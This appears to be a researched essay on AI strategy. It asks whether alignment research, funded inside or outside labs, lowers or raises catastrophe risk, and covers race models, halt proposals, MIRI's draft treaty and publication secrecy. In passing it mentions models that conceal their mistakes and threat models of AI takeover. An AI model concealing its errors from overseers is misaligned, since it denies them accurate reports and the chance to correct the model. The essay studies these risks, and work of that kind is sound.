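2. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version that it understands better is safer. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.
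3. The game ends when one state wins or a disaster harms both. A disaster is worse for each state than losing.

In this model, a safety improvement lowers the risk of deploying the most powerful version. This can reduce total risk by making each deployment safer, or raise it by leading states that were holding back to deploy.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is low (0.3), one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk. They describe how the states behave at different levels of risk, and the approximate total risk follows from the model's rules.

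| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 16% |
| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 6% |

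Research that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting it to 6% leaves the world slightly worse off than before, because the states were so cautious when the risk was 25%.

Stafford and colleagues proved that safety research can increase total risk when the two states are tied at level 2. For this to happen, the weaker version must already have a low enough risk of disaster, and its chance of failing harmlessly must be neither too high nor too low. Total risk then jumps when research lowers the most powerful version's risk from just above a certain threshold to just below it, and falls again as research lowers that risk further. Computer calculations over a wide range of values suggested that the same is true when one state is ahead. These results compare only the safest patterns of behaviour that the states could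 sustain. They also held under several changes to the model, including more than two racers and disasters that harm only the state responsible.

The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* simplifies the main condition for backfiring to competitors not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire among racers who are already being careful. In the model, higher enmity never lowers total risk, but it makes backfiring less likely because bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous systems already.

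Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large. They also suggest that it may be better to make a less powerful system safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one.

### Are the labs holding back?

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers a related model for exploring whether safety breakthroughs always make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation explains that competition can completely cancel a safety gain if companies are holding back performance for the sake of safety. But companies that care little about safety are already building the most powerful systems they can afford, so they can't easily turn a safety gain into extra performance, and the gain reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that a net rise in risk is an edge case in this model that depends on restrictive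 assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice.

So it matters how much restraint the labs show now. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. Companies that accept that much risk are hardly holding back, so safety research would reduce risk in the ordinary way. But OpenAI restricted experiments on its most capable model in August 2026 and shelved a release in September, so safety concerns now constrain at least one leading lab. If this restraint grows, risk compensation will become a bigger concern.

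The models fit the labs poorly in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a single winner and that only the winner's safety matters. But several labs now sell similar products and release new ones every few months, and a lab in third place could still cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states earn nothing until somebody wins, whereas a lab earns revenue from each release and so has a reason to deploy even when it isn't worried about a rival. The models also assume that racers know the risks they are running.

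In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Endless racing is possible in their model when the risk is low but not when it is high, which is another form of risk compensation. The models also differ on secrecy, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew least about capabilities.

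Subsidizing the most careful labs doesn't reliably promote safety if their competitors are almost as careful, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models the price of computing power.

### Have safety gains led anyone to speed up?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has sped up because safety improved. New safeguards often arrive together with a more capable model, and either could explain a bolder release. RLHF is a plausible case of safety work speeding up a release, since it probably made OpenAI more willing to offer ChatGPT to the public. Conversely, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with the release it shelved if an alignment method had kept the model within its users' limits.

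Anthropic's former promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards would have built risk compensation into company policy. Under such a rule, better safeguards let a lab continue when it would otherwise have to pause. This need not raise total risk, but it means some of the benefit of safety research goes into building more powerful systems.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to risk in a simple race. They paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The player who got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

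If risk compensation were strong, players should have taken more chances when the maximum was 60% than when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered this comparison and found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later. It differed more from the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards.

Players responded much more clearly to their rivals. When a player was tied with a rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The game was also short, and a player's setback hurt nobody else. In a real race, a developer suffers only part of the harm from a disaster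 and so has less reason to be careful.

### Research that reveals danger

Safety research that shows how dangerous systems are can slow a race, even if it makes no system safer. Suppose developers will accept a total risk of 20% and believe that each unit of speed adds 5%, so they move at a speed of 4. If each unit actually adds 10%, the total risk is 40%. A test that revealed this would lead them to halve their speed, which would cut the total risk to 20%.

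Redwood Research thinks evidence of danger works best on a developer who shares the researcher's values but is less worried, because that developer will be glad to know. It works less well on a company that adopts safety measures only to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. Such a company will choose the measures that reassure those groups, which may not be the ones the evidence calls for.

The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that warnings can make things worse if there is no regulation. Cautious labs would respond by adopting more safeguards and slowing down. Reckless labs would carry on, attract the investment and take the lead, then use their more capable models to pull further ahead. The author concedes that the weakest premise may be that cautious labs develop more slowly.

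The argument holds only if the reckless labs speed up. In the invented example, two labs that each move at a speed of 2, with a 10% risk per unit of speed, create a total risk of 40%. If a warning leads the cautious lab to halve its speed, total risk falls to 30%. It goes above 40% only if the reckless lab speeds up by more than the cautious lab slowed down. That could happen if investors moved their money to the reckless lab, but a cautious lab's restraint may also lead others to slow down. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe, although those who had fallen behind were still tempted to catch up by taking risks. The players could see each other's choices after every round, whereas labs can often hide theirs.

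## On what conditions do advocates of a halt support alignment funding?

Halt advocates want governments to stop development towards superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. Most favour alignment research, because a halt can end safely only if somebody works out what safety requires. They disagree about what has to happen before funding it does much good. Some want the halt first, some would fund research while development slows, some would support only researchers outside the labs, and a few want safety research to stop.

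Advocates of a halt mostly address their plans to governments, and few of the plans cover whether anyone should fund a lab's safety team while the race continues. A group's position on such funding therefore often has to be inferred from its view of alignment research in general.

### MIRI puts the halt first

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It began a large research push in 2017. Nate Soares, then its head, wrote in 2020 that the push had "largely failed".

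In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they had found the public and politicians more receptive to warnings than expected. They thought most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or in ways that assumed those difficulties away. They also expected their policy work to fail, but thought every other plan was less likely to succeed.

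The update kept alignment research among MIRI's activities. A staff member has since written that MIRI still sponsors some alignment research and expects to sponsor more, but that its leaders stopped supporting Agent Foundations, its long-running theoretical programme, because they had lost too much hope in it. In a dissenting footnote, Lisa Thiergart, another staff member, wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, and expected to achieve more in the short term by influencing decision-makers at labs than by seeking substantial regulation. The update does not discuss whether donors should fund safety teams at labs.

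MIRI's priorities come from the difficulty of alignment rather than from spillover or legitimization. Replying to a comment on the update, a staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. MIRI does not publish its research by default because it worries about spillover, but that worry affects how it does the work more than whether the work is worth funding.

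Someone can think alignment is far too hard and still want to fund it, as the invented numbers from earlier sections illustrate. Suppose a safe superintelligence requires 40 units of alignment progress, the field makes one unit a year, and dangerous systems are ten years away. Without a halt, the field reaches 10 units in that time, or 20 if it doubles in size, and neither is enough. With a halt, the field needs 30 extra years at its present size, but only 10 if it has doubled. Extra researchers would therefore help a great deal, but only if governments impose a halt. But someone who thinks the requirement might be only 15 units would want to double the field now, with or without a halt.

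A commenter on the update was roughly that optimistic, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein, so a lack of visible progress may be weak evidence about how near a solution is. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, while the median MIRI researcher in a late 2023 poll expected human-level general AI in nine. If both are right, the two dates are close enough for extra research to matter. But the commenter wanted more people pursuing their own approaches, which is not an obvious reason to fund a large team at a lab.

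### Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers first

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stricter view than MIRI as a whole. According to a footnote in the 2024 update, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather make people smarter, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to those people. But Soares said in 2023 that interpretability badly needed to grow, so he saw value in at least some research of this kind.

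*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. One chapter compares present-day alignment work to alchemy. On that view, the objection to funding alignment work at a lab is that the work cannot succeed, whether or not it has side effects.

Soares sees another advantage in making people smarter. He argues that regulators would find it hard to tell when AI development was safe enough to resume, whereas enhancing people carries far lower risks and has much clearer signs of success.

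### What MIRI's draft treaty would do to alignment research

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI neither exempts alignment research by name nor bans it. Its rules depend on what the work does and how much computing power it uses, regardless of its purpose.

One set of rules limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. Developers could freely train a model with up to $10^{22}$ operations. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, they would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Above $10^{24}$, training would be illegal. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at $10^{23}$.

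Much alignment work would fit under these limits. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, reinforcement learning for OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model used about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly half the level at which approval becomes necessary. Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ and would have needed the inspectors' consent. Each attempt by Anthropic's automated researchers in August 2026 took about half an hour on one chip, probably using less than a thousandth of the computation that requires approval. An independent researcher could also keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored facilities.

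The other set of rules covers research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes better training methods that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the computing power needed to build them. An international technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and share it for review. They could not fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it.

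| Alignment work | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Studying the internal workings of an existing model | Unrestricted, unless the findings lead to much better training methods |
| Fine-tuning an existing model to behave better | Needs approval above $10^{22}$ operations and is illegal above $10^{23}$; the method itself could be restricted |
| Finding a much cheaper way to train general models | Controlled or prohibited, even if the aim is safety |
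| Training a model above $10^{24}$ operations to test its safety | Illegal without a special exemption |

RLHF would have been hard to classify. A regulator might have seen it as a dramatic saving in computing power, because it let small models please users more than much larger ones did, or merely as a way to make existing abilities easier to use. The draft lets the technical body interpret and change these boundaries. The body's head could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

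The technical body could also grant exemptions from the limits on training, and Scher and colleagues list "safety evaluations" among the possible grounds. Either country could veto an exemption. A safety team that needed a larger model would therefore need both governments not to object, and each might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse.

The verification rules would also affect people who now work on safety at labs. The draft suggests interviewing researchers in fields close to restricted work, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for using incentives as well as penalties. Paying former capabilities researchers to study alignment would be a natural extension,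 though the draft does not propose it.

Nobody has yet settled whether alignment research should be restricted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the draft and examines how governments could check compliance, but deliberately leaves open which research they should restrict.

Critics of the draft object that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research. More capable models make better research assistants and experimental subjects, and alignment researchers benefit from large amounts of computing power. Defenders reply that researchers could ask the international body for more computing power, and that the field can learn a lot from the models it already has.

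In the draft, Scher and colleagues are less favorable to AI research assistants. They think governments would have to control the use, as well as the training, of any system able to automate a substantial part of AI development. They accept that automating alignment research "might work" if the labs had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today. But early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust, so they call the approach an irresponsible gamble. They name OpenAI's former Superalignment team and Anthropic's Alignment Science team as pursuing it. This is the proposal's clearest statement on lab alignment work, and it concerns the chance of failure rather than side effects.

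### When alignment research would end a halt

Success in alignment research is one of the conditions for lifting these treaties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft, describes a halt that lasts until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher thought this might take decades of dedicated research. MIRI's draft adds other possible conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build advanced AI.

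Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such an agreement might end. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris Agreement, has criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only explain how a single country can leave.

Finke considers having a council of experts judge whether the risk has fallen far enough. Governments might not trust the council, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently or want to take more or less risk. The council could instead publish a list of problems to solve, as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems. The list could include finding ways to prove that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Such a list would make it easier to tell whether researchers had met the condition, but harder to be sure that AI was then safe.

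Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition governments choose, whether or not doing so reduces the danger the condition was meant to capture. A halt tied to alignment would therefore give labs a much stronger commercial reason to fund alignment research than they have now, but also a reason to exaggerate the results. He recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the limits.

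### PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI is a grassroots movement that campaigns for an international treaty. Its proposal would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety, by which it means scientific consensus and proof that alignment has been solved. The plan therefore requires alignment research, but PauseAI's main demands do not include funding it at labs. Like MIRI, PauseAI argues mainly from the fact that alignment is unsolved. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has also criticised safety researchers for taking jobs at labs, a criticism closer to the legitimization objection.

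*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and then build a stable international system to oversee AI. They would develop the science needed to build transformative AI under human control only after that. ControlAI puts the halt first because it thinks nobody yet has the science to control such systems. The plan's demands concern what companies may build and who regulates them, and it sets no separate condition for funding a lab's alignment team in the meantime.

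The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked for both a pause and safety funding in its 2023 open letter. It called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. It also asked that AI research concentrate on making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and better aligned, and that governments provide robust funding for technical safety research. The institute thus welcomed alignment work by labs during a pause, but it did not ask for the public funding to go specifically to labs.

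The institute also organised the late-2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories would lift the ban only if there were both strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety, which would require a lot of alignment research. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as someone who goes further and thinks people should never develop certain levels of AI capability.

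### Plan A: fund research while slowing development

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more pessimistic about politics than MIRI's draft. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's position as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Plan A calls for alignment research to continue throughout the slowdown, including at the companies.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, list four principles behind the deal:

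- buying time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves
- making AI research completely transparent
- spreading AI widely, so that no company or government gets far ahead
- making progress reversible, by destroying the data centres built under the deal if it collapses

In the Plan A scenario, countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts but is cheaper and faster. Large numbers of people would then have years to use these systems for alignment research. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely, so Plan A can become something close to a halt, though at a higher level of capability than MIRI would accept.

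Kokotajlo wants a slowdown because hidden failures take time to find. Researchers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess and perhaps restart training with a different design. He thinks that without a deal the labs would have a few months, which would probably not be enough. Even with Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Spillover matters less under this plan because regulation would limit how quickly anyone could use a new method, and publication would stop any one lab from keeping the advantage to itself. The plan does not require anyone to show first that lab safety work has small side effects.

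It also does not recommend funding a lab's safety team as a substitute for a deal. Rodriguez and Cox list actions for listeners, including building devices to verify compliance, tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research. Their example is 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development, with no minimum for alignment. Kokotajlo also thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

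According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo wants Plan A to serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. Someone who calls for a ban on data centres, for example, should be able to explain where it leads and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A.

### Plan S: a longer and stricter pause

Plan A also describes Plan S, a complete and long-lasting pause. According to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, Plan A raises two main objections to it. The pause would almost certainly break down within years or decades, and the race would restart, possibly between countries on worse terms. It also could not stop every secret project, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that one would succeed.

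These objections depend partly on what alignment researchers would do with the time a halt would give them. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender of its choice argued that a deal brings much less benefit if, while it lasts, countries neither advance AI much nor use it heavily for valuable work. Plan A gets its large alignment workforce from AI systems that Plan S would not allow anyone to build. A supporter of Plan S has to expect either that a smaller group of people can do the work over a much longer time, or that the world will become wiser and safer for other reasons.

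One author wrote in the same discussion that Plan S, the stricter option, "might even be better than Plan A". Commenters suggested several versions of Plan S.

One proposal was to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, including the factories and the machines that equip them. Its proponent thought the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give governments time to revive a failed pause. The proponent trusted governments to control physical objects much more than algorithms, and doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A Plan A author replied that secret projects would be more dangerous after such a dismantling, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which gives little advantage when everyone else has plenty, might be decisive once everyone else has given theirs up.

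Another commenter, who had helped produce the scenario, suggested keeping the supply of computing power very low while letting research on algorithms continue. This alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Alignment researchers would be free to publish and experiment, but would have far less computing power than under Plan A.

A third commenter, much like Yudkowsky and Soares, wanted to use the time to make people smarter, and thought that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The author who replied was not convinced that greater intelligence would make people more cautious, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent. He also thought that raising a whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years. If alignment is as hard as the commenter believes,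 though, 40 years might be a reasonable time to wait.

### Should alignment research be open?

Plan A and MIRI's draft differ sharply over publication. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes openness as the "beating heart" of Plan A, because countries would rely on it to decide what to regulate. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo argues that this would improve safety research and let outsiders spot dangerous practices and see what values companies put into their systems.

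A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks letting researchers communicate freely could be fatal, because somebody may publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little. The commenter points out that Google DeepMind's parent company gave away the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. The commenter would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime, as governments have done with radar and nuclear weapons, and would have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's labs.

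This is a spillover objection, but it applies to all AI research. It also goes further than the 2023 argument over publishing interpretability research, in which even those who favoured secrecy expected researchers to adopt it voluntarily.

The author who answered the commenter accepted that secrecy would have some benefits, but worried that it would make it harder for the public to assess the risks and for outsiders to check companies' safety claims. He was open to stricter rules if the political will for them appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage. Another commenter argued that if the American and Chinese governments both had a very efficient algorithm that nobody else knew about, each could run it secretly, and neither could easily tell what the other was doing.

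The critic conceded that this would still be terrible, estimating a 95% chance of extinction within three years even if only those two governments had the algorithm. The critic thought restricting publication was worthwhile mainly because it would delay the discovery and leave more time for an unexpected rescue.

Supporters of openness also suggested that it might slow research by itself, since companies have less reason to invent things they must share with rivals. Others replied that being first is still valuable, and that researchers like to work where they can publish. According to a commenter, one of Plan A's authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

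Under Plan A, an alignment discovery with a large capabilities spillover, such as a new equivalent of RLHF, would reach every lab at once, and governments would have to control how labs used it. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body might prohibit the research, which would make it illegal to fund or publish. Plan A is better for an alignment method that only works if every lab adopts it, while the draft is safer for one that makes powerful systems much cheaper to build.

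### Support for work outside the labs

The same critic of Plan A comes closest to saying that people should support alignment research only outside the labs. The critic would let MIRI and the independent researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes continue, even though their work carries some risk of extinction, but says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should stop. The critic puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if the three companies' research continues in anything like its present form.

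The proposed test is how much computing power the research needs. The critic supports researchers whose work is largely theoretical and who might not need much computing power for decades, so a chip shortage would hold back the labs but not these researchers. The test is convenient for a regulator, but it would also rule out most experiments on large models, including those by academics and government institutes. Someone who thinks alignment researchers need to study powerful systems directly would see that as the proposal's main drawback.

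Some advocates would move the work to an international body. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, co-wrote a 2023 proposal for a multinational consortium. Scher and colleagues group it with other plans for a joint global project to avoid racing. MIRI's draft also mentions a globally monitored project, but only as something that might exist by the time the halt ends. Moving the work would mainly address the danger of competition between companies, and would also prevent any single company from using the research to improve its reputation.

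### No support for safety research

*The case for stopping AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, rejects the research itself. It argues that AI systems currently fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures will leave only ones that people cannot understand or anticipate. It also objects to commercial spillover, arguing that safety researchers do AI developers a large economic service. Kokotajlo shares the fear of hidden failures, but he wants more time and many more researchers to look for them, whereas the post expresses doubt that human minds can repair a superintelligence bit by bit.

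Stop AI, a group that uses non-violent civil resistance, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its reasons include human extinction and mass job losses, but it also believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". No alignment result could satisfy that requirement, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would surpass human thought. Under such a ban, alignment research could still make today's systems more reliable, but it would not be a step towards lifting the ban.

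## Would those conditions answer the objections?

Halt advocates address most of their conditions to governments, but a funder could turn many of them into rules for its own grants. Critics of the labs have suggested others. Each rule deals with only some of the side effects and has drawbacks.

To compare them, suppose a foundation has $30 million for one of three projects. A lab's interpretability team wants to study why its newest model makes mistakes and when it conceals them. A theory group outside the labs studies when people could justifiably trust a system much smarter than they are. A university team wants to build a benchmark for AI work that people struggle to check, a research area that UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* proposes. The figures below are invented and use the same scale as before, where the whole alignment field makes one unit of progress a year and a slowdown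 is worth ten.

| Project | Progress added | Lost to spillover | Lost to legitimization | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab interpretability team | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Outside theory group | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| University benchmark | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The lab team's spillover brings dangerous systems two weeks sooner, and its reassuring effect lowers the chance of a slowdown by 0.3 percentage points. The benchmark also has small side effects, since developers can use it to improve their models and advertise high scores. If there are no rules, the foundation should choose the lab.

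### Fund only researchers outside the labs

This rule mainly addresses legitimization. A lab can't easily present research as proof of its own diligence if somebody else employs the researchers.

A company can still get credit by paying for the work. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million fund, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the 101 on the shortlist. OpenAI says its money does not influence that process, so the arrangement protects the research from the donor quite well. It does less to stop OpenAI from using the grant to improve its reputation, since the company announced it on its own website alongside a defence of its policy of releasing increasingly capable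 systems step by step. But refusing the money would have cost the fund £5.6 million, enough for at least five projects at the programme's usual maximum of £1 million each.

Sequent, a nonprofit founded in 2026 and since renamed Resolution, went further in separating itself from the labs. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. Irving now leads it. The founders think the labs' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that things will go well. They call most lab methods reactive, meaning that they work without showing when they will stop working.

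Joining a lab would have given the founders access to models, security and a view of how training runs unfold. They said they stayed out because they believe lab safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, and because if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, "we might need to yell". Clark, in *Import AI 461*, also valued the group's ability to raise the alarm if it thinks the labs are doing something dangerous. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so his view is at least a sign that some people at the labs accept the arrangement.

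Moving alignment research outside AI companies does little about spillover. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also be misused. It also hopes to work with labs on making models better at theoretical alignment research. Ngo objects that such models will also be better at capabilities research, and this objection applies wherever the researchers work.

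The main drawback of the rule is lost access to frontier models and computing power. Resolution predicts that labs will keep some of their best models from wide release for long periods. A lab might refuse to share them with outsiders who lack strong security, or might be unable to share them if others have a say in the decision. One argument for a single large organisation is that it can spread the cost of security over many projects.

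How much this matters depends on the research. Theorists can often manage without the newest model, and OpenAI itself says there are many kinds of useful inquiry in which labs have no lasting advantage. Experimenters lose more without it. Anthropic was able to test its automated researchers' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no clear gain. An outside team might have published the method without finding this out. Outsiders who rely on a lab for access also have a reason not to offend it.

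Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a philanthropic grant that took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The grant lets Resolution pay well above nonprofit norms, though it doesn't match the shares that labs give their staff. Resolution also expects new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. If that money arrives, much of the independent field could depend on wealth that grows when the labs do well.

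In the example, the rule excludes the lab team, so the foundation funds the benchmark and gets a net value of 0.04 instead of 0.05. The interpretability researchers could leave the lab and apply again. Without access to the newest model, their work might add only 0.06, but if its spillover fell to 0.02 and its reassuring effect to zero, its net value would match the benchmark's 0.04.

### Choose topics with little commercial use

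Research done outside AI companies can still be commercially valuable. The Alignment Project gave a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict and steer. According to UK AISI, they will also test whether a change to the transformer's attention mechanism makes training faster and improves performance, which AI companies would want to use if it worked.

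A rule about topics therefore addresses spillover more directly than a rule about employers. MIRI's logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is about as uncommercial as any alignment research. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that machine learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to. It was meant to make the people who developed it less confused about how reasoning works.

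But a funder can judge only a topic's present uses. Soares explained why by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and lower bound for each result, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computation faster, and an alignment result of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory also looks harmless, since it can't identify cats in photographs by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought successful work on the foundations of alignment could resemble either one, and that researchers might need years to see which.

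Labs also have little reason to adopt work with no commercial use, so it may never affect a real system. The rule doesn't address legitimization either, because a lobbyist can cite such work as easily as commercially useful research.

Under this rule, the foundation could still fund part of a team's work. It could pay the lab's researchers to study only how the model conceals mistakes, and leave the mistakes themselves to the product teams. If progress fell to 0.10 and spillover to 0.01, the project would be worth 0.06, more than without the rule.

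### Withhold results that raise capability

MIRI has the longest public record of following this rule. From 2018 it kept most results internal unless staff decided to release one, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Preventing spillover was only part of the reason. Soares thought half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a lot of time to write up. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group.

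Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers, get outside feedback and persuade donors, and other alignment researchers would learn less from its work. He still expected a net gain in speed. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because it would produce data about its effects.

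The evidence does not give a clear answer. The main closed project, a research push that began in 2017, tried to find a new basis for AI that people could align, without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's networks. When Soares dropped it as the main focus in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he did not know whether the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory was to blame. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, an employee gave the personal view that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

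MIRI still published some research despite its secrecy. In 2020 its researchers released Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner has considered. Secrecy also did not drive donors away, at least at first. MIRI received about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds of it from one funder, Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million.

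This record doesn't establish that secrecy caused the failure, because open research often fails too. It also doesn't establish that secrecy prevented any spillover, since a failed project probably had few dangerous results to leak. The clearest drawback of the secrecy is that outsiders know very little about what MIRI tried, so another group could spend years on the same failed approach.

People who worked under this arrangement have had doubts about it. One researcher recalled that MIRI staff were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, and had to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. A member of a later team that worked with Soares concluded that the team should have shared more. The fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up capabilities. This person very roughly estimated a 15% chance that it was useful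 for speeding up capabilities, and a chance that it would then spread of 15% if the team was careful or 50% if it talked to many people, for a combined risk of about 2% to 8%. During the project, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gives a risk of 7% to 22%. Soares replied that thinking he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities was very different from being confident in any one of them.

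Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its policy on dangerous information partly so that others could shame it if it broke the policy. Publishing a policy takes little effort and improves on informal secrecy, because outsiders can ask whether the company followed its procedure even though they can't read the withheld results.

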